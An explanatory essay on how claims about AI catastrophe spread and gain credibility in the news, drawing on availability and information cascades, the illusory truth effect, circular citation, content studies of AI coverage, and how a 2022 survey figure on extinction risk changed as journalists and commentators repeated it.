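# Media Coverage of AI Risk and How Contested Claims Gain Credibility

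## How a claim about AI catastrophe becomes news and gains credibility

Media coverage of AI risk is the reporting and public commentary on harm that artificial intelligence might do, from biased hiring software and lost jobs to human extinction. For years, extinction was a topic for AI researchers, philosophers and a few online forums. It entered general news after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and politicians then took it up. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a week in September 2026 when a Republican senator and a Labour member of the British parliament both responded within about two days to one departing employee's warning.

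Most people hear warnings about AI catastrophe from journalists, or from posts that journalists then write about, and very few can check them. How seriously they take a warning depends a good deal on how often they hear it and who else seems to take it seriously. Relying on these cues is reasonable when a subject requires specialist knowledge, but it means a claim can gain credibility without anyone having learned anything new.

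A contested claim is one that informed people disagree about and the available evidence does not settle. A catastrophe claim is a claim that AI could kill or permanently disempower most or all people. Catastrophe claims are contested because they mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, so there are no past cases to count. The evidence is indirect and comes from arguments, tests on present models, forecasts and expert judgement. The wording also matters, because "AI could cause extinction", "there is a 10% chance that it will" and "it probably will" are separate claims, and a person can accept the first while thinking the last absurd.

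Three questions about any such claim are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether many people repeat it, and whether many people believe it. Arguments and experiments help answer the first, article counts the second, and opinion polls the third. Any of these answers can differ from the others. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives two American examples. Collisions with deer killed 100 people in 1996, but the press seldom mentioned the danger. Every Christmas, the press ran stories about a holiday surge in suicides, although the suicide rate between Thanksgiving and New Year was no higher than usual. Repetition can also differ from belief, because people sometimes repeat claims in public that they privately doubt.

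### How journalists choose and build a story

Editors have far more possible stories than space or staff, and they choose partly by news values, which are features such as conflict, novelty or a famous name that make them more likely to run a story. A catastrophe claim can have several of these at once. The stakes it describes are very high, a warning from a company's own employee adds conflict, and a warning from a Nobel laureate adds a famous name. A laboratory report that a worrying behaviour appeared in a few per cent of test runs, under conditions that take a page to describe, has less news value, and a report that the behaviour did not appear has almost none. An editor can choose the catastrophe story without believing the claim or wanting to frighten anybody. Kuran and Sunstein argue that an ordinary wish for a larger audience generally leads outlets to stress danger over safety and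 to give some risks much more room than others.

The reporter then needs a frame, an angle that defines what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. Suppose a researcher quits an AI company and warns that its products may become impossible to control. One reporter writes about a safety failure that the company caused and regulation could fix. Another writes about a race between rival firms, in which no single firm is to blame and only a treaty would help. A business reporter may ignore the danger and ask how the departure affects the company's fundraising. Every sentence in these articles can be accurate, and their readers will still have different ideas of what happened.

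Few reporters can judge a technical argument about machine learning before the day's deadline, so they quote people whose position gives them credibility, such as ministers, company heads and prize-winning professors. Attribution also protects the reporter. "AI could wipe out humanity, says leading scientist" is accurate if the scientist said so, even if the claim about AI is false. The reporter has verified only the quotation, but a reader who trusts the newspaper may assume that it checked the claim too. Editors also influence how wide the range of opinion appears. Kuran and Sunstein observe that editors typically pick commentators whose views are close to their own, so readers see a lively disagreement and miss the assumptions all sides share.

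Deadlines encourage news outlets to copy one another. A news agency sends one story to hundreds of subscribers, and other outlets rewrite a competitor's scoop within the hour, linking to it but doing no new interviews, so twenty articles may rely on a single interview. Kuran and Sunstein cite a small test of how little checking can happen. Journalism students at the University of Tennessee wrote a fake press release in the name of campaigners against "political correctness" and sent it to a large number of papers. Most ignored it, but many ran the story immediately without contacting the supposed villains, and one embellished it with its own details.

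Someone other than the reporter often writes the headline, after the article is finished. Online headlines have to compete for clicks, and hedges are the first words cut. Since many people read only the headline, the version of a claim with the fewest qualifications tends to have the most readers.

### Availability cascades

Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, wanted to explain why a few alarming stories keep growing when most fade within days. They started from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible as people hear it more often, so more of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still.

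Two motives drive the spread of a claim. Some people have little information of their own and adopt what others appear to believe. Others care about their standing and say what they think their neighbours, colleagues or voters want to hear. An official who privately considers a chemical spill harmless may still call for action, so as not to look careless if opinion turns. The two motives reinforce each other because listeners cannot easily tell a sincere endorsement from a prudent one. As some doubters fall silent, the rest feel increasingly odd for doubting.

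Some people start cascades deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and say they can be found anywhere in society, including government, the press, charities, businesses and even households. They draw attention to a vivid case, link it to an existing fear and pass selected information to sympathetic reporters. For example, companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise the most outlandish damages awards, and environmental groups publicise the worst spills. Their motives may be selfish or altruistic, and Kuran and Sunstein think many, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say.

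The main case in the article is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old waterway where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs read frightening stories in the local paper, began going door to door, and became president of the homeowners' association. Her group decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol, which, she wrote, "was a way of keeping us in the news". In 1980 a study reporting chromosome damage among residents leaked before other scientists had reviewed it, and the New York Times put it on the front page. People who urged caution were accused of joining a cover-up. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. Scientists later discredited the chromosome study, and in 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported no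 evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had proved the site posed a significant risk to anyone. They take most of this history from Gibbs's own book and one by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist.

Kuran and Sunstein use "cascade" for the spread of concern about real dangers as well as false alarms. They chose their three main cases because they considered them costly mistakes, so those cases cannot show how often cascades spread mistakes. They also write that campaigns of this kind often do good by breaking through apathy about a real problem that few people had dared to raise. For example, if global warming is serious but people who stress its gravity are seen as fanatics, those who privately agree will keep quiet, and it may take a determined campaigner to get them to speak up. The same pressures can also make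 most of a society dismiss a grave danger.

The September 2026 warning about AI passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one from 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg argues that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the difference in reach is no evidence that the later warning deserved more belief.

### What repetition does to one reader

A cascade requires many people, but repetition can also make a claim more credible to one person. People rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students to rate their confidence in the truth or falsity of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The statements were plausible but obscure, and covered politics,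 sport, the arts and other fields. Twenty appeared in every session and the others only once. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others did not change. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements.

The usual explanation is fluency. A familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. It often is one, which is presumably why the habit survives, but repetition alone produces the same feeling.

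A more recent experiment used material closer to contested public claims. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, showed 296 American adults 36 statements, half of them conspiracy theories and half false trivia, and asked how interesting each one was. Immediately afterwards, the participants rated the truth of those 36 statements and 36 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The two kinds of statement were about equally plausible when new, averaging 2.83 for conspiracy theories and 2.80 for trivia. Repeated statements averaged 2.91 for conspiracy theories and 2.95 for trivia.

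These shifts are small. The average participant still leaned towards "false" after the repetition, and a rise of 0.08 on a six-point scale would not turn a sceptic into a believer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and also found a small effect, a little over a third of a standard deviation, after correcting for small studies' tendency to report inflated results. It is harder to say whether dozens of exposures over several years add up to much more, but in the 1977 experiment the second repetition added less than the first.

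Bowes and Fazio note that earlier work found repetition had the smallest effects on belief in statements that people consider either absurd or obviously right. This leaves more room for it to affect claims between those extremes, where many readers would place a claim about AI catastrophe. Knowledge offers limited protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) extends the finding to people who already hold the opposing view, and there is no reason to expect repetition to work differently for slogans dismissing AI risk than for slogans proclaiming it. Attention when people first encounter a claim does help. Ye and colleagues found that the effect varied with the task people had at that point and with explicit signals of accuracy, and they recommend getting readers to judge truth early. They also cite work in which repetition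 did not reliably increase belief in headlines phrased as questions.

### Circular citation

Citations should guard against these problems by letting readers trace a claim to its evidence, but this fails when citation is circular, meaning that sources appear to confirm one another but all rest on the same original. The citations don't have to form an actual circle. For example, a laboratory publishes a result, a newspaper reports it, a think tank cites the newspaper, a minister quotes the think tank, and a second newspaper reports the minister's remarks. Anyone who looks up the claim will find five sources that all depend on the laboratory's result.

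Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations across the entire literature on one medical claim. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and found 675 citations between them. Ten papers with original data were especially important. Four supported the claim, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Among these six, three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands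 of fibres.

Of the 214 citations to this original data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Greenberg found that other researchers left out the critical results, which nobody had refuted.

Review articles also added much to the claim's credibility. Greenberg counted citation paths, or chains of citations linking one paper to another, and found 220,553 that supported the claim. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data on the question. The number of supportive paths grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007. The wording became more certain as papers cited one another. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits do come before other damage. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim,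 although three of its five patients showed no sign of the protein.

When Greenberg redrew the network as it would have looked had authors cited both sides evenly, supportive and critical papers had comparable authority. The evidence left open a question that citation had made look settled, so it would be wrong to conclude that the claim was false, and Greenberg did not. This was one claim in one specialty, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, but there are other cases. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) applied a similar method to two familiar figures about irrigation, one on food and one on water. The water network alone held 2,926 documents. The study followed the citations to their ends and counted how many chains stopped at a document that gave no source or did not contain the claim.

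News articles cite fewer sources than medical papers, and journalists have much less time, so the same thing could easily happen to a striking number about AI.

### What a hundred endorsements are worth

Bias and haste explain a good deal of this, but a crowd can also reach a wrong conclusion when everyone in it reasons well. An information cascade is a sequence in which people reasonably copy earlier judgments and stop adding what they know themselves. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out the mathematics of cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people act one after another. Each has a private signal, which is an imperfect piece of information, and can see what earlier people did but not their signals.

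Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and each person's signal is right two times in three. Each signal in favour then doubles the odds that it is true, and each signal against halves them. People endorse the claim if they think it is probably true, reject it if they think it is probably false, and follow their own signal if the odds are even.

| Person | Odds implied by earlier voices | Odds if own signal is in favour | Odds if own signal is against | What the person does |
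|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Follows own signal |
| Second, after one endorsement | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Follows own signal |
| Third, after two endorsements | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Endorses either way |
| 101st, after a hundred endorsements | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Endorses either way |

The first two endorsements each reveal a signal, and together they bring the odds to 4 to 1. Even if the third person's signal points the other way, it cuts the odds only to 2 to 1, which still favours the claim, so the third person endorses it too. Because that person would have endorsed the claim either way, the fourth person learns nothing from the third endorsement and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of everyone afterwards, so a hundred endorsements support the same 4 to 1 odds as the first two.

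If the claim is false, the first two signals both mislead one time in nine (one third times one third). When the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the process restarts with the next pair, so a false claim eventually produces a cascade of endorsement one time in five. Bikhchandani and colleagues used a slightly different rule, under which a person facing even odds tosses a coin. The second endorsement is then weaker evidence, so two endorsements favor the claim by only 5 to 2. Under this rule, the first two people both endorse a false claim two times in nine.

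If the same hundred people had shared their signals, with 67 favouring the claim and 33 against, the surplus of 34 favourable signals would have put the odds at 2 to the power of 34, or about 17 billion to 1. But nearly all of that information stays private. The consensus is brittle because it rests on no more than two signals. If one public report then points against the claim, and is as reliable as a single private signal, the odds fall from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1. The next person whose own signal is unfavourable is back at even odds and rejects the claim, despite the hundred endorsements.

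Real endorsers are less alike than those in the model. Some know far more than others, and many explain their reasoning. Kuran and Sunstein point out that the number of endorsers alone does not persuade people, who discount speakers with an obvious stake and distrust some institutions on principle. The model fits best when the public sees only an act, such as a signature on an open letter, a repost or a resignation. It fits much less well when a person publishes an experiment or argument that others can inspect, because later judgements can then build on the evidence or reasoning itself.

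Given that difference, a reader can ask in every case what each new speaker knew that earlier speakers had not already supplied. Only independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not derive from a source already counted, should change the view of a reader who has already heard the claim. In the example above, a third person who disclosed a favourable signal would raise the odds from 4:1 to 8:1, while one who merely agreed would leave them unchanged. An employee who has read unpublished test results may add independent evidence when a more famous signatory does not, and so may a critic who goes back to the data and finds a mistake. Often a new speaker adds something, but less than it seems. When two professors reach the same conclusion after reading the same paper, their separate judgements of the argument count for something, but the paper counts only once.

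The test applies equally to people who call the warnings a sales pitch, or criti-hype, a term for criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' inflated claims about its power. Ten columns that repeat one critic's suspicion provide about as much evidence as the suspicion alone. Repeating a claim without new evidence makes it neither more nor less likely to be true.

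## What studies of AI news coverage have measured

Repetition can affect readers only if they encounter a claim, so it matters how often the news includes claims about AI catastrophe and who makes them. Researchers study this through content analysis, in which they collect articles by a fixed rule, sort them into categories and count them.

Their results bear on a long-running dispute about whether AI news is mainly promotional or mainly alarmist. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, reports that many computer scientists and technologists privately complain of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots, but he thinks the larger problem is that reporters take the industry's claims at face value. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that journalists give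 speculation about extinction so much room that present harms, such as discrimination, get too little coverage. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt adds that reporters seldom look into who promotes the warnings.

### A business story before ChatGPT

An early study, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (Reuters Institute, December 2018), combined counts with close reading to examine eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with industry products, announcements or initiatives, a broad category that included running shoes and sex robots. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and universities about 17%. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

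The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), changed one of these findings. The study found that 33% of sources were from industry, but the release reported that 33% of articles were "based on industry sources". An article that quotes one executive and two professors draws a third of its sources from industry, but few people would describe it as based on industry sources. Greenberg found similar changes in the meaning of claims in medical papers.

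Later writers have also cited the study for opposite purposes. Roe and Perkins (2023), who put its sample at 760 articles, cite it in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* to support the view that British news media dwell on sensational existential threats. Nielsen cites it to show that industry leads the coverage. The published key findings fit Nielsen's reading better. Journalists often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI and presented AI products as answers to public problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery.

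Research elsewhere found similar results. Nielsen cites a Canadian team, which found that news outlets treated AI more as business than as science, and a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found largely positive evaluations of AI. Most of this work predates the boom in chatbot coverage.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives a less enthusiastic picture of coverage in the last year before the boom. It examined 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables and generally agreed closely when they coded the same ones. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37%. The most common complaint, present in over half, was that AI did not work well enough. Only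 five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to human existence. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, usually in articles critical of the idea.

The average combines newspapers that differed in their coverage. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and 58% of those stressed benefits. In the other two papers combined, 50 articles stressed costs and 37 stressed benefits, so without the Journal the researchers would have found that coverage in leading American newspapers leaned negative.

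### Who gets quoted

Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, searched coverage from September 1980 to September 2019 in 34 British and 80 American news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in each country. Ten people received 77% of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. More than half of the academics in each country had no mentions.

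Academic standing did not explain the difference, since the researchers found no significant relation between a person's citations and appearances in the news. Company ties predicted news appearances much better. Across both countries, the 16% of academics with an industry affiliation received 65% of the news mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. Large press offices may explain some of this, but prominence could also lead to the affiliation, because technology companies hire academics who are already well known.

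Interviews with British technology journalists suggest why they keep quoting the same experts. Finding a new expert takes time, and the new expert may be dull. When a source speaks well, one journalist said, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Others admitted to reusing quotes from press releases or rival outlets, so a researcher who appears in one article tends to appear in several. Someone who reads thirty articles quoting professors may therefore see the opinions of only a few professors.

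An article's tone is correlated with the sources it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues found that when articles quoted only sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% when articles quoted no such sources. Former company employees appeared in 32 articles, more than half of which stressed costs. Activists appeared in only eight articles. The sources did not necessarily determine the tone, because an article's subject influences both. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company that made the product, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call other sources. Journalists can also supply criticism themselves, and a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested parties still stressed costs.

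A more recent count, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) by the media-measurement firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 major outlets across 37 markets. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, and Elon Musk received 27%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a rival company that presents itself as especially concerned with safety, received 4%. These figures measure how often the leaders appeared, not whether they were warning about AI or promoting it.

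### More coverage and more danger after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *A Semi-Automated Narrative Analysis Through Frame Semantics*, studied 5,846 articles from the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months on either side of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. They classified more than 49,000 sentences, partly with software, by the kind of situation each one describes. Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the launch, from what was already a historical high. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and AI became more closely associated with danger.

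British headlines from early 2023 show alarm about AI most clearly. Roe and Perkins searched a news database for headlines from 1 January to 30 May that named AI, ChatGPT or a similar system, and found 671. They read the headlines and grouped them into six themes, which they acknowledge leaves room for subtle bias. The largest theme, "Impending Danger", had 248 headlines, or 37%. Another 26% explained what AI was or described a new product, and 13% concerned helpful uses. The number of headlines per month grew from 38 in January to 195 in May. Left-wing and right-wing papers did not differ much.

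The "Impending Danger" theme covered far more than extinction. It included one headline warning of "annihilation" and another saying that AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk. The 37% is therefore the share of headlines that warned of some kind of danger, and the share about human extinction was lower by an unknown amount.

The best available estimate of how much AI news coverage concerns catastrophe itself comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They used GDELT, a database of online news, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, and retrieved the text of 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI and classified those effects by type. The existential category covered human extinction, loss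 of control over AI leading to war, and AI that works against human interests.

The team published each category as a share of the 16,312 articles that reported harm. The last column below converts these figures into shares of all 42,853 AI articles. One article can count in several rows.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
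| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

About one AI article in 36 mentioned an existential risk. The share mainly about that subject was probably smaller, because a single passing mention was enough for an article to count.

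The numbers are approximate. Two researchers labelled 1,060 of the effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the same effects in a plainly wrong category. The team dropped six of its twelve categories because the model recognised them too poorly, so the table does not rank every kind of risk. Paywalls and missing pages also excluded nearly three-quarters of the articles the team wanted. Still, the gap between existential and societal risk is sevenfold, which errors of this size are unlikely to reverse.

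Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles reporting harm from Europe and from the Middle East, and was least common in those from Africa. Right-wing outlets raised it in 9.1% of such articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked more closely at these national and political differences in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a paper for the AI ethics conference AIES. They used GPT-4o to sort the harms reported in 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven domains. The model's choices agreed well with 300 labels made by hand. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

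Extinction has no category of its own in this paper. It falls under AI system safety, failures and limitations, a category that also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to get around. This category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Within it, left-wing American outlets tended to write about unreliable products, while right-wing outlets concentrated on systems that might cause mass harm or extinction, so two outlets could have the same score while covering entirely different dangers.

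The higher figure for right-wing outlets in the 27-country study fits this pattern, but the two papers are not independent evidence for it. The same researchers took articles from the same database and months, and sorted them with the same language model. Many of the articles probably appear in both studies.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied the story that the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil told about AI from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's announcement of the research, *Less hype, more drama*, gives no article count or percentages. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its future as a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Magalhães and Smit call the underlying message "open-ended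 technological inevitability", meaning that AI will change everything, nobody knows how, and stopping it is not really an option.

Magalhães concludes that journalists did not systematically hype AI but still served the interests of large technology companies by giving little space to people who wanted to resist it. An article can frighten readers and leave them thinking the technology is unstoppable. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) points to similar assumptions of inevitability in research on German journalism, and to Chinese reporting on ChatGPT that repeatedly relied on technology companies and their executives.

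### Why the findings seem to conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing headlines, which are written to attract clicks, with full articles. One headline that Roe and Perkins classed as "Impending Danger" was about Elon Musk's plan to launch a chatbot, "TruthGPT", after he warned of "annihilation". Under the rules of the 2018 study, the article beneath it could also count as news about an industry product. Both classifications would be correct, since a story can be promotional and alarmist at once.

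The 2018 study and most of the research in the 30-study review cover a period when journalists had few prominent extinction warnings to report, so they cannot show how the media covered AI in 2023, when such warnings became frequent. The evidence for the months after ChatGPT's launch is mixed. Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies in which coverage put more emphasis on risks than before, and a preprint in which positive coverage still dominated.

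The number of stories about a topic can also grow without its share of coverage rising. If extinction stays at 3% of AI coverage while the volume of coverage grows tenfold, readers will come across ten times as many stories about extinction. Among the British headlines, there would have been about 14 danger headlines in January 2023 and 72 in May if they had made up 37% of the total in every month. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share, so a theme can decline on that measure while the number of reports about it rises.

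Averages over a long period can hide short bursts of coverage. In an invented example, a country's newspapers publish 200 articles about AI in an ordinary week, six of them about extinction. In one week of the year, a dramatic warning doubles the number of AI articles to 400, and 224 of those are about extinction. Extinction is then the subject of 5% of the year's AI articles, even though it reached 56% in that week.

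| Invented example | AI articles | Articles about extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 ordinary weeks | 10,200 | 306 | 3% |
| One exceptional week | 400 | 224 | 56% |
| Whole year | 10,600 | 530 | 5% |

Extinction made up 5% of AI coverage over the whole year, but 42% of the extinction articles appeared in the same seven days. People who follow only the biggest news stories may therefore remember little else from that year's AI coverage. Article counts treat a front-page story and a short item on an inside page as equal, although far more people may see the front page.

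In every long period that researchers have measured, extinction was a small part of AI coverage, well behind jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination, so these studies do not support the complaint that AI news is mainly about doom. The complaint that it is mainly promotional has good support for the years before ChatGPT and weaker support afterwards, when danger became a common theme. The reliance on company sources is well documented for the earlier period, and the 2025 figures suggest that chief executives still receive a great deal of attention. But company sources can warn about AI as well as promote it, so frequent quotes from industry do not by themselves make coverage reassuring.

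All of these samples predate September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. The closest in date is Carma's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), which covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets but stops at the end of June. As of early December 2026, no published count appears to include September. News samples would miss part of the surge anyway, because they leave out social media posts and most paid promotion. To measure the part that appeared in the news, researchers would need to count articles week by week and separate coverage of extinction from coverage of ordinary software failures.

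## The survey figure that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

In the spring of 2023, television programs and newspapers reported that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. This well-known figure came from a real survey, but almost everyone who repeated it changed it slightly. Because the survey is public and most of the retellings are dated, it is easy to trace how the claim changed as people passed it on, which article counts can't show.

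### What AI Impacts asked

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, listed everyone who had published at the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, two major meetings on machine learning. It split the list at random with another survey team and contacted about 4,271 people from its share. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them (17%) replied, some only in part.

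Each respondent saw a random selection of questions, three of which concerned catastrophe. For the broadest one, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day. It then asked how positive or negative they expected the overall impact on humanity to be in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good", with a surge in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

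AI Impacts also asked some respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked almost the same question, but with the cause narrowed to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and gave a median answer of 10%.

Those two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise or come from the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that can make a specific story seem more likely than a general one.

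Noise is a real possibility with groups this small. The 2022 report said only that "a subset of participants" received the extinction questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later paper by the same team (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), gives the exact numbers. The question about five outcomes was answered by 559 people, the general question about extinction by 149, and the one about loss of control by 162. With 162 answers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, not counting any bias from who chose to reply.

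### What a median of 10% means

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe: 0, 0, 1, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50%. The two middle answers are both 10%, so the median is 10%. Six of the ten gave 10% or more, so it is correct to report that at least half see at least a 10% chance. Six also gave 10% or less, so it is equally correct to report that at least half see at most a 10% chance.

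Only two of the ten chose 10%, and none thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. The median also doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are. In the table below, the six lowest answers stay the same and the other four change.

| Ten invented answers (%) | Median | Mean | How many gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 | 10% | 14.1% | 6 |
| 0, 0, 1, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10% | 6.6% | 6 |
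| 0, 0, 1, 5, 10, 10, 99, 99, 99, 99 | 10% | 42.2% | 6 |

The same headline would fit all three groups, even though four people in the last group are almost certain of disaster and nobody in the middle one gave an answer above 10%. The real answers also varied widely. A quarter of respondents gave zero, while some gave very high numbers, which pulled the mean up to 14% when the median was 5%. AI Impacts published every individual answer to the five-outcome question in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (8 March 2023).

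### From a private talk to the headlines

The next day, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* describes it as a private gathering in San Francisco for leading technologists and decision-makers. In the transcript, Harris tells the audience that half of AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct" because of our inability to control AI, then repeats the claim.

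The figure matches the median answer of 10% to the loss-of-control question. But Harris left out the 17% response rate, and so presented the respondents' answers as the view of AI researchers in general. He also left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which turned the result into a claim about extinction alone, something AI Impacts had not measured. A respondent who expected humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines could have answered the question with a high probability while thinking extinction very unlikely.

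Harris then asked whether the audience would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would die. The comparison is vivid and easy to repeat, but it makes the survey respondents seem better informed than they were. Aircraft engineers can inspect the plane and consult decades of crash records, while the respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built.

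By 23 March the figure had reached NBC Nightly News, which told viewers that "nearly half said they believe there's at least a 10% chance" of an extremely bad outcome like human extinction (WilliamKiely, 2023, *Transcript*). This short item was more accurate than the talk because it matched the 48% in the report and kept the words "extremely bad". However, NBC did not report the response rate or that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist.

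Harris and Raskin repeated the figure on 24 March in a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The essay opened with the plane comparison. They wrote that the survey had covered "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them saw "a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction". They also restored, in brackets, the phrase about disempowerment that the talk had dropped.

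The essay also made other details less accurate. More than 700 people answered some part of the survey, but only 162 answered the question with the 10% median. Respondents qualified by having a paper at one of two conferences, not by holding a senior position at a leading company. The essay also gave the cause as "future A.I. systems", without mentioning loss of control. That wording fits the general question, where the median was 5%, so fewer than half of the 149 people who answered it can have given 10% or more. The three writers had in effect combined the wording of one question with the result of another. They did link to the original report, which many writers don't do, and readers could have found both medians and the response rate there.

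Later writers often relied on the talk or the essay. In April, a column on the South African technology site Stuff (2023) quoted the essay's figure and gave the sample as "700 AI academics and researchers". The columnist introduced Harari by saying that when he writes about something, "it is as if the world's conscience is speaking". Harari's reputation is a good reason to read his essay, but he had no information about the survey beyond what was in its report.

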